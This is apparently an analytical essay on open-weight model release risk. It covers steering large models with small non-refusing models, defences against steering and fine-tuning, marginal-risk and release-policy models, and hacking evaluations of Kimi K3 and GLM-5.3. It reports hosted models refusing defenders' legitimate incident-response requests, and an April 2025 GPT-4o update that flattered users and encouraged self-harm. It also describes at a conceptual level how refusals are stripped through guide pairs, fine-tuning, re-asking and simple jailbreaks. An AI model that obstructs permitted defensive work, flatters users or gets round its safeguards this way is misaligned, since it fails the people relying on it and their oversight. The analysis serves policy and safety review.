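Steering uses a model's outputs, while fine-tuning changes its weights, so a defence that only makes the weights respond more slowly to training does nothing against steering. The clearest example is Rosati and colleagues' rescaled models, which produce the same outputs as before rescaling, so a guide pair would steer them in the same way. Training a model to resist fine-tuning may change its outputs somewhat, but any protection against steering would be a side effect.

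Stronger refusals make a model harder to steer because they widen the margin an attacker has to overcome, but that margin matters less to someone who can train the refusals away.

Filtering dangerous material out of the large model's training data affects both fine-tuning and steering. Steering can still remove a refusal, but it can't supply the missing knowledge, so the model may answer a dangerous question and get the answer wrong. An attacker could train a small guide model on the missing material, but much of what the guide learns may not reach the large model, so fine-tuning the large model directly would probably restore more.

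| Defence | Steering a hosted model | Steering downloaded weights | Fine-tuning downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding token probabilities | Blocks logit arithmetic, but not selection among answers | No effect | No effect |
| Unusual vocabulary | An obstacle if the user can't see the full distribution | Slows generation | No effect |
| Classifiers and enforced guidance | Can block harmful text whatever its origin | The user can switch them off | The user can switch them off |
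| Wider refusal margin | Requires greater strength | Requires greater strength | Little effect |
| Slower response to training | No effect | No effect | Raises the cost, unless a faster attack exists |
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model knows | Limits what the model knows | Under $100 of computation in published tests, plus the cost of suitable data |

Developers could also try to make unsafe guides scarce, since steering a model away from alignment works poorly without a small model that doesn't refuse, but it is too late to do this with existing models. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. An attacker who finds a suitable one can use it for free.

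## What this means for releasing model weights

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to judge the danger beforehand. One measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should measure the risk of an open model against its substitutes, as Commey explains in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). They also said that the benefits and the harms of open models both arise because anyone can customise them and nobody can monitor their use well.

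Steering adds to marginal risk only when it is the easiest way, or the only way, to get a harmful result from the model. That depends partly on how much harm the model's refusals were preventing, and recent tests of open models suggest that they often prevent very little.

### Kimi K3 and the gap between open and hosted models

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Four days before the weights came out, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

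One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that had been the most capable open model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

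The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and had been deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies only to small, poorly defended systems.

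How much risk the release of Kimi K3 added depends on the baseline. Compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, Kimi K3 added six more steps and an occasional complete attack. It added no new ability compared with the best US models, but the evaluators had switched off those models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. GLM-5.2 is therefore the better baseline for an attacker whose requests the hosted models refuse, unless the attacker can easily jailbreak a hosted model that is capable enough, in which case that model is the better baseline.

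Steering would have added almost nothing to these results, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Other recent open models are similar. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. A guide pair that removes refusals is useful only for models that refuse, such as gpt-oss-120b, which largely resisted the original steering method.

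The baseline also moves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British institute AISI estimates that open models trail the best hosted ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched a hosted model four months older. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

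Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models and $46 with GLM-5.2. A release that adds a lot of risk in July may therefore add little by the following spring, so a developer can reduce the marginal risk by waiting, without changing the model. The total risk may still be rising, because each small addition becomes part of the baseline for the next release.

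### Assessing related models together

Because a small model can steer a large one, reviewers have a reason to consider more than the model they are testing. A reviewer who tests models separately could approve a small model that never refuses, because it knows little, and a large aligned model, because it refuses harmful requests. Together, the two may give an attacker the large model's knowledge without its refusals. The order of release doesn't matter, since a small model published next year could steer a large one that people downloaded this year.

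Developers often publish a model in several sizes that share a vocabulary, each in a base and an aligned version, which makes the simple steering formula easy to apply. But the published experiments suggest that these models alone are a poor source of unsafe guides. Zhao and colleagues' attack was far weaker when the unsafe model was an ordinary base model than when it was a small model that no longer refused. A developer who publishes a small aligned model therefore supplies one of the two models in a strong pair. Someone else still has to make the other by training the refusals away, but thousands of modified models are already in circulation, so the developer should assume that someone will.

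If a developer wants refusals to matter, publishing the large base model deserves more scrutiny than publishing a smaller model from the same family. An attacker who can get useful answers from the large base model doesn't need a small model to steer it, and emulated disalignment can make its text even more harmful.

Methods that work on bytes instead of tokens let one developer's small models steer a large model from another developer's family. A review limited to the developer's own models would therefore miss some of the small models that could steer a large one. It would also be unfair to block a small model merely because it might steer another developer's large model, since almost any small model might.

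The main objection is that an attacker rarely needs a guide. In tests by CAISI, the American institute, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI added that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. AISI likewise describes refusal training as often easy to reverse, and it overcame the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, by asking again. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer model, costs about $1,200. Steering could save an attacker at most that much, and asking again costs even less. By the cheapest-route rule, a new guide therefore doesn't lower the cost of an attack.

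This objection is right about most current open models, but it has exceptions. If a developer keeps a large model's weights private but lets customers see its token probabilities, publishing small relatives with the same vocabulary may give those customers a new way to steer the large model. Very large models may be another exception, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators just to run Kimi K3. Which small guides are available will also matter more as safeguards get better at resisting fine-tuning.

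### Who gains from a release

Marginal risk also depends on who is using the model. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe listed factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. These include whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place. Commey turns those two factors into a mathematical model of four release policies:

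- Controlled access: the developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model.
- Defender-first release: selected defenders get the model early, and the weights become public later.
- Safeguarded open weights: the weights become public at once, with default safeguards.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the weights become public at once, with almost no safeguards.

The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

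Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay. They might steal the weights, train a rival model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release. Each group has a constant rate λ of finding one, which gives:

P(substitute within t years) = 1 − exp(−λt)

The average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add, so each new route shortens the average wait.

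Releasing the weights gives everyone the model immediately. If q is how useful the model is to a group, the expected capability that a release adds for that group at time t is:

gain = q × exp(−λt)

The exponential is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. After one year it is 50% for defenders and 39% for adversaries, so if the model is equally useful to both, a release adds more to the defenders. In general, it adds more to defenders when:

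q(defenders) / q(adversaries) > exp( −(λ(adversaries) − λ(defenders)) × t )

Whether a release helps adversaries or defenders more can depend on the time horizon. Commey's main example assumes that the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, a release helps adversaries more for about the first seven months and defenders more after that. Two reviewers using the same figures could therefore disagree if one considers the next month and the other considers the next year.

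The conclusion also reverses if defenders are the ones who find substitutes quickly. In one of Commey's boundary cases, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5 per year, and the model is equally useful to both. After a year without a release, 82% of adversaries but 22% of defenders would still lack a substitute. Publishing the weights would then add 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

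Nobody has measured these rates. AISI's gap of four to seven months is the time between the release dates of comparable models, not the time a particular group needs to put one to use. Public weights alone don't enable a small hospital to run Kimi K3, but a state agency could probably run it. Greater capability is also not the same as greater harm or protection, so Commey weighs each group's gain separately and also counts the losses that follow from being unable to recall the weights.

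### Why removable safeguards can still help

Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other way to get a substitute for the model, so releasing it gives them nearly its full benefit. They are also the most likely to give up when a model refuses. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove any safeguard and that safeguards deter some opportunistic misuse. Safeguards also cause friction by obstructing legitimate work.

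Leaving aside one-off costs, the yearly benefit of adding safeguards to an open release is:

benefit = (share deterred × casual misuse) − (friction × value of defensive work) − other benefits lost

In Commey's main example, casual misuse would cause 0.62 units of harm a year without safeguards. Safeguards deter 62% of it, which prevents 0.38 units, but they also obstruct 13% of defensive work. If one unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, defensive work is worth 1.50 units a year, so obstructing it loses about 0.20 units. Other lost benefits come to 0.06. Safeguards therefore have a net benefit of about 0.13 units a year, even though every sophisticated user removes them. They would stop being worthwhile if they deterred less than about 41% of casual misuse.

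Steering could lower that share if someone packaged a large model and an unsafe guide into a program that anyone could install. Users would then need less of the skill that many of them lack, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. But a modified copy of the large model would have the same effect and be simpler to use, since it is one model instead of three. Such a copy is probably a bigger threat to the deterrent value of safeguards than any guide.

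Safeguards have also obstructed defenders in practice. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company's response team used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, the hosted models the team tried first refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. The incident shows that an open model can be valuable because it doesn't refuse such requests, though a single case doesn't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

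### What a head start is worth

A defender-first release helps only if the selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

P(success) = μ / (μ + λ) × ( 1 − exp( −(μ + λ) × τ ) )

μ is the defenders' rate and λ is the adversaries'. With Commey's main values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time and a one-month head start only 18%. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better. A developer's announcement of a long head start therefore shows little until defenders have deployed something.

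Z.ai tried a short version of this policy with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It released the weights within weeks. On Commey's main values, that is too little time for most defenders to protect themselves, although some flaws take only days to fix.

### How the four policies compare

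Commey calculated which policy was best for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the rates, the amount of casual misuse and the benefits of access. The table also gives each policy's welfare score in the main example, where higher is better, and the share of combinations in which it was best when the inputs could vary over a wider range.

| Policy | Score in main example | Best policy, standard ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
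|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Safeguarded open release scored best in 43.6% of the combinations Commey chose. That figure is not the probability that the policy is right, and it would change with a different choice of combinations. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Many of the results were also close. Defender-first release scored best in 642 combinations, but its lead was less than 0.01 in 118 of them.

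The calculation is more useful for finding out which facts matter. The share of combinations that favoured controlled access rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse to 38.2% in the highest. It fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for adversaries' access to substitutes to 12.9% in the fastest. In this model, the amount of harm that unskilled people would do matters more than whether China or a criminal group would get the capability anyway, which is often the focus of debates about release. Casual misuse is also what refusals affect most directly, so a developer who wants to know whether steering changes the case for release should ask how many casual users it would enable.

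Commey's conclusions depend on the structure of the model as well as its ranges. In the model, the benefits of the three kinds of release always keep the same order, and no single event can give both adversaries and defenders a substitute. In practice, a rival could do that by publishing its own weights.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 drew public attention to these arguments in the autumn of 2026. Z.ai trained it specifically to find software flaws. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. It was weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

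On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in the spring and released only to selected defenders. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, also reported by Vonk, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Differences this small could be chance. AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate of the gap didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. By August, GLM-5.3 had nearly repeated that jump.

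Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they accepted that the same abilities help defenders. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to hosted models, but other testers broadly agree about the model's ability. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

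The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of them. But a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, so it provides little evidence about the longer term.

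Harm from open models is easier to see when the output itself is harmful. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The contrast with hacking fits Commey's emphasis on casual misuse, and it suggests that policy should differ between kinds of open models.

The disagreement is also political. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both companies have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips people need to run models themselves and Anthropic sells access to its models. Commey's analysis of incentives applies to both. A company that profits from controlled access may restrict a model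 more than is good for society, and one that profits from wide adoption may release too much because others suffer the harm from misuse.

Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute, sees the technology as a public good and considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. That argument doesn't depend on security. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, considered other ways to pursue the aims of open release, some of whose benefits may not require publishing the weights. For example, outside researchers can examine a model under supervision, but supervised access does much less for a country or company that fears losing its supplier.

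Casper and colleagues accept these benefits and point out that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. But they worry that mistakes become permanent. When an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a related point about Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*. Most AI policy assumes that a few companies control the strongest models, so governments can act through them. Clark expects widely available models to undermine that assumption but also to bring a boom in entrepreneurship.

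Steering has hardly featured in this dispute. The testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards without steering, and the model's critics mostly object to what it can do. If Z.ai had made the refusals much stronger, guide pairs and fine-tuning would have mattered more, and the dispute would have centered on how long the refusals could last.

### Current rules

US federal policy supports open models and concentrates its controls on hardware. Commey's review, which runs to 24 July 2026, cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the government backed open-weight models and called for stronger enforcement of limits on advanced chips. Such limits may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. In a draft guideline, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asks developers to consider marginal risk and to evaluate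 models separately for each kind of misuse.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them against attack and reduce the risks they find, whether or not the weights are public.

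A threshold of this kind does not cover small guide models. Training a 7B model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. The strictest duties could therefore apply to a large model but not to the small one that steers it. Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy because it would also cover many harmless models. It would make more sense for the large model's developer to include smaller models from the same family in its tests.

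China promotes open models and regulates generative AI services offered to the public. Under its Interim Measures of 2023, companies that provide these services have duties concerning content, data and privacy, and some must pass a security assessment. The rules don't cover research or internal use, and Commey notes that they give the government no power to recall copies of a model held abroad. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts think tighter regulation could be imminent now that Chinese models are close to the frontier.

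### What a release review should test

A review should start by testing what the model can do with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 by fine-tuning the model adversarially before publishing it. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 came close to such a test only because the model's safeguards didn't interfere. If a model does refuse, a low score may reflect its refusals rather than its ability, so testers need to remove the refusals and then measure whether the model completes harmful tasks correctly. Many of the steering experiments counted refusal phrases, which doesn't measure whether the model can do the tasks.

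Testers should also try adding abilities to a model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. On the set of 100 hacking tasks that Anthropic used, GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Anyone could already download the GLM-5.2 weights, so a well-funded adversary could have attempted something similar. For a model trained on filtered data, the equivalent test is to measure how much it costs to restore the missing knowledge.

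The next step is to test the large model with related small models steering it. The developer already has its own small base and aligned models, and can make a small version for internal use that doesn't refuse requests. It should also test suitable models from other developers, particularly ones with the same vocabulary. In each test, the developer also needs to score the small unsafe model by itself. If the steered large model does no better, the combination adds no capability worth worrying about, however few requests it refuses. If it does much better, the developer has found a risk that neither model showed separately.

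The review should then use these results to compare every known route, including jailbreaks, fine-tuning, steering, the unsafe guide alone and rival models. It should report the cost of the cheapest route for each kind of adversary, because a state and an amateur face different costs. That cost should include hardware, skill, computation and the work of checking answers. Developers can publish the figure without the method. Knowing that a safeguard costs, say, $1,000 to remove helps others judge a release, while instructions for removing it would mainly help attackers.

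Testers have little time to do all this. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, and the two governments' institutes could run only some of their tests. Clark describes a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for developers to share their strongest models with a US standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Staged release would also give testers more time, because developers would offer a hosted version before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues list it among the methods that need more research.

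A review also goes out of date. Commey suggests reopening it when a foreign developer publishes a comparable model, when running costs fall sharply, when someone removes the safeguards, or when defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. The release of a new small model that could serve as a guide should also prompt a new review. By then the developer can no longer withdraw the large model, but it can still decide whether to publish the small one, and it can warn the people who run the large one.
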